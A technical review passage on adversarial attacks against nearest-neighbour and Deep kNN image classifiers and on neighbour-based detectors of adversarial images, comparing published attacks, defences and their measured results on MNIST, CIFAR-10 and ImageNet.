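$$\min_\delta\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} w_i\,\sigma\left(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,$$

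with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a guide of the target class and −1 for a guide of the true class. With target-class guides only, each term is close to 0 when the guide is near enough to vote and close to 1 when it is not, so the sum is a soft count of the votes the attacker still lacks.

In the four-picture example from the start of the report, the third neighbour of the cat at the origin is 2.24 away, and the gradient of the vote is zero. With the two dogs as guides, a threshold of 2.24 and the paper's steepness of $\alpha=4$, the sum falls at a rate of 0.20 as the cat starts to move right. The far dog, which has to become a neighbour for the vote to change, accounts for 0.17 of this, and the near dog, which is already counted in the vote, accounts for 0.03.

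For DkNN, the guides are the 75 examples of one wrong class whose first-layer features are closest to the input's. The threshold at each layer is the average distance from a training example to its k-th neighbour. The attack fixes the guides and thresholds at the start, then takes 400 gradient steps. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a change of variables keeps every pixel within the budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack adds a penalty for the perturbation's length. The "unconstrained" ℓ2 version penalises any nonzero perturbation but sets no hard limit on its length.

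### The 2019 results on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN with its original settings, including k = 75, and it labelled 98.83% of unaltered test images correctly. They compared their attack with Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack and with a baseline. The adaptive attack alters an image so that its first-layer features match those of a single guide image, and the baseline moves the image towards the average image of another class. The table gives mean distances over successful attacks only.

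| Attack on DkNN | Limit | Accuracy | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a class average | none | 13.13% | 4.41 |
| Single guide, first layer | none | 16.02% | 3.46 |
| Single guide, first layer | ℓ2 of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 |
| Single guide, first layer | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 |
| Sigmoid attack | none | 0.00% | 2.16 |
| Sigmoid attack | ℓ2 of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 |
| Sigmoid attack | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 |

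At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, accuracy was 88.91% under the earlier attack and 17.44% under the new one. At 0.3, the new attack made DkNN misclassify every image. Papernot and McDaniel had changed DkNN's label on only 19.6% of images at that budget, so nearly all the robustness in their adaptive test appeared because their attack was weak.

At the first layer, the neighbours of the altered images generally still belong to the true class, while at the last layer almost all belong to the wrong one. Papernot and McDaniel were therefore right that the first layer is hard to fool, but this only partly supports their original argument for DkNN, because the attacker can win the overall vote without that layer.

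The same attack was much less effective against kNN on raw pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 reduced accuracy from 95.74% to 85.14%. Sitawarin and Wagner speculate that 0.2 may be too small a budget, and that ℓ∞ may be the wrong norm for attacking a classifier that relies on Euclidean distance. The second explanation is plausible because an ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel, while the smallest Euclidean change that reaches another class may require large changes to a few pixels, such as those that close a gap in a stroke.

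The accuracy of 85.14% is probably also due to a weak attack. With no limit on perturbation size, the attack reduced the pixel classifier's accuracy to 9.89%, but with a mean ℓ2 distance of 6.57. The 2020 attack needed only 2.19 for a pixel classifier with k = 5. Wang and colleagues, using their exact method for k = 1, had already found errors on 27.06% of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. These classifiers differ in k, and the 2019 one used cosine distance, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, 85.14% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and probably a loose one.

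### What the 2020 attack corrected

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner kept the guides and the gradient descent but changed the objective. If $d_i$ is the Euclidean distance from the altered image $x+\delta$ to guide $i$, the newer attack solves

$$\min_\delta\ \ c\,\|\delta\|_2^2+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left\{0,\ \Delta+w_i\,(d_i^2-\eta^2)\right\}.$$

This version is for raw pixels. For DkNN, the attack measures distances between features and sums the second term over the layers.

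The hinge, $\max\{0,\cdot\}$, replaces the sigmoid. It is zero once a guide is on the desired side of the threshold and otherwise grows with the squared distance, so it keeps pulling on such a guide at any distance. A sigmoid flattens out far from the threshold: with $\alpha=4$, a guide 2 units outside it exerts about 1/750 of the pull of a guide right at the threshold. This matters little for cosine distance, which has a narrow range, but Euclidean distances can be much larger, and the exponential in the sigmoid can then overflow or underflow. The small constant $\Delta$, such as 0.00001, prevents the attack from stopping at an exact tie between the classes.

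The 2019 attack also fixed its threshold at the start, although the distance to the k-th neighbour changes as the image moves. In the four-picture example, the third neighbour is 2.24 from the cat at the start but 2.60 away when the vote changes. With a threshold fixed at 2.24, the far dog would not count as a neighbour until the cat had moved 0.76 to the right, nearly twice the 0.40 needed. Guides can also go out of date, because the moving image may approach examples of its own class that were too far away to matter at first. The 2020 attack therefore recomputes the threshold and the guides at regular intervals, every 20 steps in the comparison on raw pixels. Recomputing them at every step would be more accurate but very slow.

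The third correction concerns the direction of the search. The 2019 formula allowed guides from the true class, but in the experiments all the guides came from the wrong class. The attack could therefore only pull the image towards those guides, which repeats the error of the straight-line walk. The 2020 attack takes half its guides from the true class and pushes the image away from them. To see why this helps, take one wrong-class guide $b$ outside the threshold and one true-class guide $a$ inside it. For an image at $z$, their two hinge terms add up to

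$$\|b-z\|^2-\|a-z\|^2+2\Delta .$$

The threshold cancels, and the direction of steepest descent is $b-a$. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the two examples, so following it is the shortest path to the boundary. With more guides, the attack mixes several such directions, so its path is only approximately the shortest.

Finally, the 2020 attack runs from several starting points. The network makes the objective non-convex, so a search that starts at the original image can get stuck before it produces a wrong vote. The attack therefore also starts from the nearest few training examples that the classifier assigns to another class. These already produce a wrong vote, and the penalty $c\|\delta\|^2$ draws the image back towards the original. In the 2020 tests, this attack succeeded on every input, while the 2019 attack failed on 3% to 6% of inputs for three of the seven neighbour-based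 classifiers.

Some smaller improvements to the attack also shorten the perturbation. The 2019 attack checked for success only at steps 320, 360 and 400, so it could go well past the boundary without recording where it crossed. The newer attack checks regularly and keeps the shortest perturbation that works. After a success, it also reduces the number of guides, because bringing in more neighbours than a majority requires lengthens the perturbation.

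### Comparison with the region-based attack

On raw pixels, gradient attacks can be compared with the region-based attack of Yang and colleagues, which solves one optimisation problem for each Voronoi cell it searches. For k = 1, it can search every cell. Sitawarin and Wagner ran this attack on full-size images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with 2,000 stored examples and 200 test images.

| k | Attack | Mean ℓ2 distance | Running time |
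|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region-based, exact | 2.48 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Region-based, 50 cells | 2.48 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.75 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Region-based, 50 cells | 2.99 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.97 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Region-based, 50 cells | 3.25 | 44 hours |
| 5 | Gradient, 2020 | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

For k = 1, the gradient attack's changes are 11% longer than necessary. Wang and colleagues had objected in general that an attack on a continuous approximation of the vote cannot find the optimal change. For k = 5, the gradient attack outperforms the region-based attack by 5% and takes less than 1/500 of the time. The region-based attack always searches 50 cells, but the number of cells grows with k, so it misses a larger share of them.

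The gradient attack beat a method that misses most of the cells, so the comparison does not show that it comes close to the true minimum. GeoAdEx, a search by Sitawarin and colleagues, starts from the gradient attack's result. For k = 3 on two small datasets, it found changes about 25% shorter than the best rival attack did. The gradient attack's lasting advantage is that it also works on learned features, whereas the region-based attack needs boundaries that are flat in pixel space.

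### Ranking the defences

Sitawarin and Wagner used the new attack to test three defences that combine a network with a neighbour vote: DkNN, their own method from *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), and a method by Dubey and colleagues. Sitawarin and Wagner's method searches a single late layer (here with k = 5). Dubey and colleagues' method searches one compressed vector that combines features from several layers (here with k = 50). Each defence was tested with features from an ordinary network and from an adversarially trained one. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the networks without a neighbour vote.

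| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | – | – | 2.83 |
| kNN on raw pixels, k = 5 | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 | – |
| DkNN, ordinary features | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| Single layer, ordinary features | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |
| Dubey et al., ordinary features | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 | – |
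| DkNN, adversarially trained features | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |
| Single layer, adversarially trained features | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 | – |
| Dubey et al., adversarially trained features | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |

Under the 2019 attack, kNN on pixels and the single-layer vote on adversarially trained features looked more robust than the adversarially trained network, but no classifier did under the 2020 attack. The better attack shortened the distances by 8% to 37%, so it also changed how the defences compare with each other. On ordinary features, DkNN and the defence of Dubey and colleagues were level at about 2.0 under the 2019 attack, but their distances fell to 1.75 and 1.26 under the 2020 attack.

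All three votes on ordinary features were easier to fool than the vote on pixels, although they were more accurate on unaltered images. This is consistent with the network turning small changes in pixels into large changes in features. However, the classifiers also differ in k and in how they measure distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

Adding a vote to the ordinary network raised the distance by 26% for DkNN and 9% for the single-layer defence, but lowered it by 10% for Dubey and colleagues' method. On the adversarially trained network, every vote lowered the distance, by 13% to 19%. Replacing ordinary features with adversarially trained ones raised it by 40% for DkNN and 90% for Dubey and colleagues' method. In these tests, robustness came mainly from how the network was trained, and the vote contributed little. The vote did recover some of the accuracy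 lost to adversarial training, most clearly in the single-layer defence, which scored 98.71% on unaltered images compared with 96.47% for the network alone.

Every distance in the table is an upper bound, and the bounds are probably not equally tight. The Carlini-Wagner attack follows the network's true gradient, while the attack on the vote follows a substitute that was 11% off in the one case where the exact answer is known. If the bounds for the neighbour votes are looser, the adversarially trained network's lead is real and may be larger than the table shows, but some or all of DkNN's lead over the ordinary network could be due to its looser bound.

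The test also used only 100 images per classifier, and the paper does not report how much the distances vary between images. Differences as small as that between 1.40 and 1.52 may not recur in a larger test. MNIST is an unusually easy dataset, and Sitawarin and Wagner do not conclude that Dubey and colleagues' defence would fail on ImageNet, for which it was designed.

The choice of norm also favoured the adversarially trained network, which had been trained against changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 3 and was then tested with an ℓ2 attack. The later paper *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* finds that, across 135 two-class tasks from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a single nearest neighbour on pixels has higher average accuracy under attack than TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. It also finds that the nearest-neighbour rule is more robust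 than almost all of 69 networks from a public robustness leaderboard when the changes differ slightly from those used in training. The 2020 ranking of kNN on pixels below adversarial training may therefore not hold for other kinds of change. These results do not make pixel distance a practical defence for photographs, because telling two classes apart is much easier than telling ten apart.

### Training a network to imitate the vote

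To obtain a gradient, *AdvKnn* (2019) trains a small network, a single fully connected layer in the experiments, to predict how an input's k nearest neighbours will vote. It then runs an ordinary attack, FGSM or BIM, through this substitute.

The training target matters. If the substitute learned only the winning label, it would learn much the same thing as the original network's last layer, since both would be predicting the correct class. The paper therefore also trains it on the full distribution of votes. Let $p_i(x)$ be the share of neighbours with label $i$, $q_i(x)$ the substitute's estimate of it, and $t$ the winning label. The loss is

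$$-\lambda\sum_x\log q_t(x)+\sum_x\sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)},$$

with $\lambda=0.3$. The second term penalises the substitute for getting the minority votes wrong, and these votes indicate which other class is closest to winning.

The table gives the accuracy of DkNN with k = 75 under each attack, first when the attack uses the original network's gradient and then when it uses the substitute's.

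| Dataset | Attack | Network's gradient | Substitute's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 54.9% | 28.1% |
| MNIST | BIM | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| SVHN | BIM | 17.9% | 10.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 16.3% | 12.9% |

The substitute imitates the neighbours at the third layer only, but it also helps against a vote over all four. An attacker does not seem to need to model every layer, because changes that alter the neighbours at one layer tend to alter them at others too. The network's own gradient worked better against a one-layer kNN on Fashion-MNIST, where BIM with that gradient left 5.8% accuracy and the substitute left 7.5%.

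Two details make the size of the gain uncertain. The MNIST and SVHN accuracies in the network-gradient column match those in Papernot and McDaniel's 2018 paper to the decimal, so they may come from that paper rather than from new tests on the rebuilt model. *AdvKnn* also claims to beat the 2019 sigmoid attack, lowering accuracy to 5.71% at a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.49, compared with 17.44% at 3.48. The paper uses the 2018 settings, which gave BIM an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, more than the sigmoid attack's 0.2. At that budget, a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.49 could alter only about 36 of the 784 pixels by the full amount, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that moves nearly every pixel at each step.

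### Attacks on colour photographs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, moved the tests to colour photographs. Their Adversarial Soft kNN attack gives each class a score based on how similar the image is to that class's closest examples. At a given layer, let $x_{c,1},\dots,x_{c,K}$ be the $K$ examples of class $c$ nearest to the original image, and let $A$ be a similarity, such as the cosine, divided by a constant that sets its scale. The loss is

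$$L=-\log\frac{S_y}{\sum_c S_c},\qquad S_c=\exp\left(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}A(x+\delta,\,x_{c,j})\right),$$

where $y$ is the true class. This is the standard training loss of a neural network, with average similarities in place of the network's class scores. The attack takes a weighted sum of this loss over the layers and increases it by projected gradient descent. It needs no threshold, and because every class appears in the denominator, it does not have to choose a target class in advance.

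The tests used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with images resized to 128 by 128 pixels. The networks were adversarially trained, and the neighbour vote used k = 5 on the third block of convolutional layers, the fourth, or both. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

| Dataset | Blocks searched | 2019 sigmoid attack | AdvKnn | ASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
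| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 and 4 | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |
| Imagenette | 3 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 34.4% |
| Imagenette | 4 | 56.5% | 44.9% | 26.7% |
| Imagenette | 3 and 4 | 58.4% | 50.5% | 34.5% |

ASK was the strongest attack in every row, leaving accuracy 13 to 24 percentage points lower than the next-best attack. However, Wang and colleagues gave every attack 20 steps, while Sitawarin and Wagner had run their sigmoid attack for 400, so it may have stopped too early. The comparison also leaves out the improved 2020 attack. ASK gains little from more steps, as accuracy for block 4 on CIFAR-10 fell only from 36.7% to 36.0% with 100 steps instead of 20.

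These experiments also test DkNN's central idea, that checking more layers leaves an attacker less freedom. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the ASK attack was 36.7% with block 4 alone, 41.0% with blocks 3 and 4, 41.5% with blocks 1 to 4, and 40.1% with all five. Searching more than two blocks therefore made almost no difference. Using more neighbours did not help either: accuracy was 40.8% with blocks 3 and 4 and k = 75. The attacker also does not need to know which layers the classifier searches. An attack aimed at blocks 3 and 4 together reduced accuracy to 38.6% when the classifier searched only block 3, and to 37.1% when it searched only block 4.

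Before the attack, a vote among 50 neighbours was unanimous for 87% of the images that resisted it and for only 23% of those that did not.

ASK also gives a second estimate of the robustness of kNN on raw MNIST pixels. With k = 5, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 76.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255 (about 0.16) and to 70.5% at 60/255 (about 0.24). The 2019 attack had left accuracy at 85.14% with a budget of 0.2, which is between these two. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 41.2% at the larger budget.

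Unlike the 2020 tests on MNIST, tests on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette favoured the neighbour vote over the network's own output. At the same budget of 8, a standard gradient attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network left 31.7% accuracy, while the neighbour vote on its blocks 3 and 4 kept 41.0% under ASK. On Imagenette the figures were 19.6% and 34.5%. The network's middle layers may be harder to attack than its output, and Wang and colleagues chose blocks 3 and 4 because they had the highest robust accuracy. But the attack on the output uses the network's exact gradient, while ASK uses an approximation of the vote, so a better attack on the vote might close the gap, as happened on MNIST between 2019 and 2020.

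## Detecting adversarial inputs from their neighbours

A wrong label does less harm if the user knows not to trust it. Papernot and McDaniel intended DkNN's credibility score to warn users about such labels. Other researchers built detectors that use an input's distances to its neighbours without taking a vote.

Adding a detector cannot make the attacker's task easier. The altered input must still be misclassified and must now also pass the detector, so the smallest change that works either stays the same or grows. The drawback is that the detector also rejects some clean inputs by mistake.

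### Attacks caught and clean inputs refused

Most detectors compute a score for each input and refuse the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more clean inputs. Most inputs are normally clean, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals can mean that a detector refuses more clean inputs than adversarial ones. Suppose that 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial, and that a detector catches 90% of them while refusing 1% of clean inputs. It then catches 9 attacks and refuses about 100 clean inputs.

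Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A useless score has an AUC of 50%. The AUC covers all thresholds, including those that refuse too many clean inputs to be practical. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught when the detector refuses 1% of clean inputs.

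Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and defeated all of them. They considered attackers who were unaware of the detector, attackers who knew its type but not its parameters, and attackers who were fully informed about it. Several detectors failed even against the unaware attacker, which is the easiest test.

### Credibility under attack

DkNN calibrates credibility on held-out clean examples, so the credibility threshold roughly equals the share of clean inputs refused. In 2019 tests on MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner found that about 55% of clean images had a credibility above 0.9, while most adversarial images were below 0.1.

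Refusing every image scoring below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%. It still let through 28% of adversarial images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, and 43% at 0.3. The attack fools DkNN on every image at the larger budget, so the 43% that pass the check would all get a wrong label.

Refusing only 1% of clean images would require a credibility threshold close to 0.01. On MNIST, any label with at least half the neighbours' votes has a credibility of at least about 0.01, so this threshold would catch little except inputs without a clear majority. On SVHN, the minimum for such labels is about 0.09, so even a threshold of 0.1 would probably catch few inputs with a solid majority.

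Adversarial images from the 2019 attack had a mean credibility of only 0.05 when the attack was set to keep the change to each image small. Mean credibility rose to 0.38 when changes with an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5 were allowed, compared with 0.66 for clean images. The attack was not designed to produce high credibility, and Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that simple adjustments, such as more guide samples or more steps, might raise it further.

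In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner changed their newer attack to aim for high credibility, so that it saved an altered image only if enough of its neighbours belonged to the target class. A wrong label alone had required a mean ℓ2 change of 1.75. Getting about 98% of the neighbours into the target class, for a credibility of at least 0.275, required 3.39, and getting all of them, for a credibility of 1, required 4.03. They judged that the two larger changes were clearly visible and contained features of the target digit. They concluded that credibility might be a good filter for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove them wrong.

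This conclusion depends on refusing everything below 0.275, a very strict threshold that would also refuse about a quarter of clean images. At a threshold of 0.1, fewer neighbours have to agree, so the attacker should need a smaller change, but the 2020 paper does not measure this.

The figure of 3.39 may also be too high, because the attack changed only its rule for saving images and still followed an objective designed to win the vote. The 2019 attack was not designed to raise credibility, yet it reached an average of 0.38 at almost the same distance. That is a weaker result than a credibility of at least 0.275 on every image.

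The choice of norm also matters. The 2019 changes at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 had an average ℓ2 length slightly above 3.39, yet they usually did not noticeably alter the digit, so an ℓ2 distance of this size does not always make an attack noticeable. Credibility makes attacks on MNIST harder, perhaps much harder under the ℓ2 norm, but neither paper shows that it stops them at a threshold most users could accept.

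### Density in feature space

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed a score that measures how densely the training data surround an input. If the network gives input $x$ the label $t$, the score is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-f(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the set of training examples with label $t$, $f$ gives the features in the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. A training example adds almost 1 to the sum if its features are very close to the input's and almost 0 if they are far away. The score is thus a soft count of neighbours, and Carlini and Wagner describe the detector as effectively a kNN on network features. It refuses inputs whose density is below a threshold.

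Feinman and colleagues also measured how much the network's output varies when they randomly switch off some of its units, a technique called dropout. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that density is meant to catch inputs far from the predicted class, while dropout is meant to catch inputs near the boundary between classes, where density works poorly. Feinman and colleagues report an AUC of 90% or more in some cases when using both scores.

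On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the density score failed even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. For 80% of test images, the closest adversarial image they found had a higher density than the original, so a minimum density threshold could not separate the two.

On MNIST the score did catch the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, so they designed an adaptive one:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\left(L(x+\delta)+\max\{-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x+\delta)-\epsilon,\,0\}\right).$$

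Here $L$ is the usual loss for reaching a chosen wrong class, and $\epsilon$ is the median of $-\log\mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The density penalty is therefore zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial image and then adjusts it until it passes the detector.

This evaded the detector, but the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change. As in the 2020 credibility test, the attack's target was higher than necessary. A detector that rejected only 1% of clean images would accept densities much lower than the median, so evading it would probably take a smaller change.

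Keeping the training data secret did not help. In one test, the defender built the detector from 95% of the training data, and the attacker estimated the density from only the other 5%. The attack still succeeded with changes of the same size.

Of the ten detectors, dropout was the hardest to evade on CIFAR-10. Attackers had to change an image about five times as much, by an ℓ2 distance of 1.1, but people still could not see the change.

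### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density measures how close a point's neighbours are but not how they are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a normal point and an adversarial point that each have 50 neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same kernel density. The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.53 at the normal point and 4.36 at the adversarial one.

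The estimate follows from the growth law behind intrinsic dimension, in which the number of examples within distance $s$ of a point grows like $s^\ell$. Let $r_k$ be the distance to the k-th nearest example. A random example within $r_k$ is then within distance $s$ with probability $(s/r_k)^\ell$, and the average of $-\log(r/r_k)$ over such examples is $1/\ell$. Averaging this quantity over the k nearest neighbours and inverting the result gives

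$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1},$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its i-th nearest neighbour. Only the ratios of the distances matter. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Suppose these neighbours lie on a flat surface, and the point moves 3 units straight off it. The distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5, which are much more alike, and the estimate rises to 4.2.

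Ma and colleagues expect adversarial changes to have a similar effect. Clean images occupy a low-dimensional part of pixel space, but an attacker can change every pixel, so the attack is likely to move an image out of that part. The image's neighbours then tend to come from more than one class, and together they spread in more directions than the examples of any single class.

To build a detector, Ma and colleagues take batches of 100 clean images and make two copies of each image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size. At every layer of the network, they estimate the dimensionality of each version from its nearest neighbours among the clean images in the batch, using 20 neighbours on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 on SVHN. They then train a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate the adversarial copies from the clean and noisy images, including the noisy ones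 so that it learns not to flag harmless noise.

The detector's AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN, compared with 95.2%, 91.4% and 87.4% for the density score. On CIFAR-10, the dimensionality estimates distinguished adversarial images only in the last layers, whereas DkNN relies on the early ones.

Ma and colleagues' 91.4% for the density score on CIFAR-10 seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the score fails there, but the two teams used different networks. Ma and colleagues also fed the score to a logistic regression, which could learn to flag unusually high densities, whereas a minimum-density threshold can flag only low ones.

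Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that added the dimensionality estimate to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on at least 95.7% of images when the detector used only one. They concluded that targeting the estimate did not make attacks harder to detect.

Athalye and colleagues conclude instead that the search got stuck, because the attack failed even with no limit on the size of the change. At each step, the gradient of the estimate depends on the image's current neighbours and does not point towards the different set of neighbours that the attacker may need to reach.

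They therefore ignored the detector and increased the attack's margin $\kappa$, so that the network misclassified the images more confidently. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 (about four of the 256 brightness levels), the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images and 98% of clean ones, so it was little better than chance.

A larger margin probably works because the argument for the detector has a gap. An image near a boundary may have neighbours from several classes, but one deep inside the wrong class can have neighbours from that class alone, so its dimensionality may look normal. Ma and colleagues had left variations in attack confidence for later work and presented their method mainly as a way to study adversarial inputs rather than as a defence.

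### Training on more confident attacks

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested whether training the detector on high-margin images would fix this weakness. The table gives their results for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Some detectors were trained only on images with the same margin as the test images, and one was trained on images with five different margins.

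| Margin $\kappa$ | AUC, same margin | Attacks caught, same margin | Attacks caught, five margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

Knowing the attacker's margin helped the detector little at high margins, and training on all five margins removed its advantage at $\kappa=0$. This suggests that the dimensionality estimates themselves separate confident adversarial images poorly, and that more training examples would not fix this. Lu and colleagues do not report how many clean images the detectors refused, so the value of catching 40% of attacks is unclear.

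The detector's performance also depended on the type of attack. EAD is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At $\kappa=0$ on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on EAD images caught only 43% of them when the final images were selected using a combination of both penalties.

In another test, the attacker created the images on a different network, without using the defended network or its detector. On MNIST, with EAD and a margin of 40, the detector caught 31% of these images, and the defended network classified less than 1% of the rest correctly. About two thirds of the images therefore passed the detector and got a wrong label.

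### Later detectors

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) combines nearest neighbours with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a network's prediction. The nearest examples may not be the most influential, so influence can add information that distance does not provide.

*GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, describes an earlier detector, BEYOND, that uses neighbours differently. BEYOND compares an input with altered copies of itself, using features from a network trained without labels. *GraphRectify*'s own final tests use attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time.

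*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests how well detectors based on feature distance withstand attacks that reverse the usual aim, making a large change to an image without changing the label the network gives it. The paper's main detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the typical features of a class, allowing for how much those features normally vary in each direction.

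On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 12 in ℓ2 distance, the detector caught every image from an attacker who did not know about it. An adaptive attacker added the feature distance to the loss and minimised both. This pulled the features of the altered images back towards those of clean images, and the detector missed the altered images. A second detector, fitted to separate data, missed them too, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's parameters.

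The attack's success depended on the weight it gave the feature distance. Its success rate fell to 77% with a weight of 0.05 and to about 11% with a weight of 1. A defender who tested only the larger weight could have wrongly concluded that the detector was robust. These results show that an attacker can follow the gradient of a feature distance directly, without the substitute that a neighbour vote requires, but they leave open how small a change would evade the detector in an ordinary attack.

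## Neighbour search over very large image collections and pretrained features

In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019), Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues find the photographs most similar to the input and classify those in its place, whereas a detector refuses images that look suspicious. On ordinary features, this defence was the easiest of the three to fool in the 2020 MNIST tests, but Dubey and colleagues designed it for ImageNet and searched up to 50 billion images.

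### Replacing an image with its natural neighbours

Dubey and colleagues treat natural images as a manifold that fills only a small part of pixel space. They hypothesise that adversarial images lie off this manifold, because an attacker chooses changes that raise a network's loss, and no physical process would have produced the resulting images. If so, moving an adversarial image to the nearest point on the manifold should undo the attack. The exact manifold is unknown, so the defence uses a huge collection of photographs as a sample of it and takes the 50 stored images closest to the input.

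The search compares features from a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. The chosen layer, near the end of the network, outputs 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. Averaging each grid leaves 2,048 numbers per image. Keeping only the directions in which the data vary most reduces these to 256. At four bytes per number, the features for a billion images take up about a terabyte. The collection of 50 billion images needed a more compact encoding. An approximate search finds the neighbours in milliseconds.

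The stored photographs need no labels, because the network classifies each of them in advance. The defence averages the class probabilities of the 50 neighbours and predicts the class with the highest average. Some neighbours belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for these the network spreads its probability thinly. The defence can therefore give more weight to neighbours that the network classifies confidently. If $s_c$ is the probability of class $c$ out of $C$ classes, and $\hat s_1\ge\hat s_2\ge\dots$ are the same probabilities in descending order, the two weights they tried are

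$$w_{\text{entropy}}=\log C+\sum_{c} s_c\log s_c,\qquad w_{\text{diversity}}=\sum_{m=2}^{21}(\hat s_1-\hat s_m)^3 .$$

The entropy and diversity weights are both zero for a neighbour whose probability is the same for every class. They differ most when the network splits the probability between two classes. With ½ on each, a neighbour gets 90% of the maximum entropy weight but only 12% of the maximum diversity weight. With a billion images, accuracy under attack was 41.5% with equal weights, 42.9% with entropy weights and 46.2% with diversity weights. On the ImageNet training set, the weights made almost no difference, presumably because every stored image there belongs to one of the classes.

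### Accuracy when the attacker ignores the defence

The main tests used ten steps of projected gradient descent against a network without the neighbour search. In the "grey-box" test the attacker had the same ResNet-50 that the defence uses, and in the "black-box" test the attacker had only a smaller network, ResNet-18. The ℓ2 length of the change was 6% of the image's. For an image of medium brightness, this typically changes each pixel by about eight of the 256 brightness levels.

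| Images searched | Unaltered | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Flickr photographs, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Social media, 1 billion with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Social media, 50 billion at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

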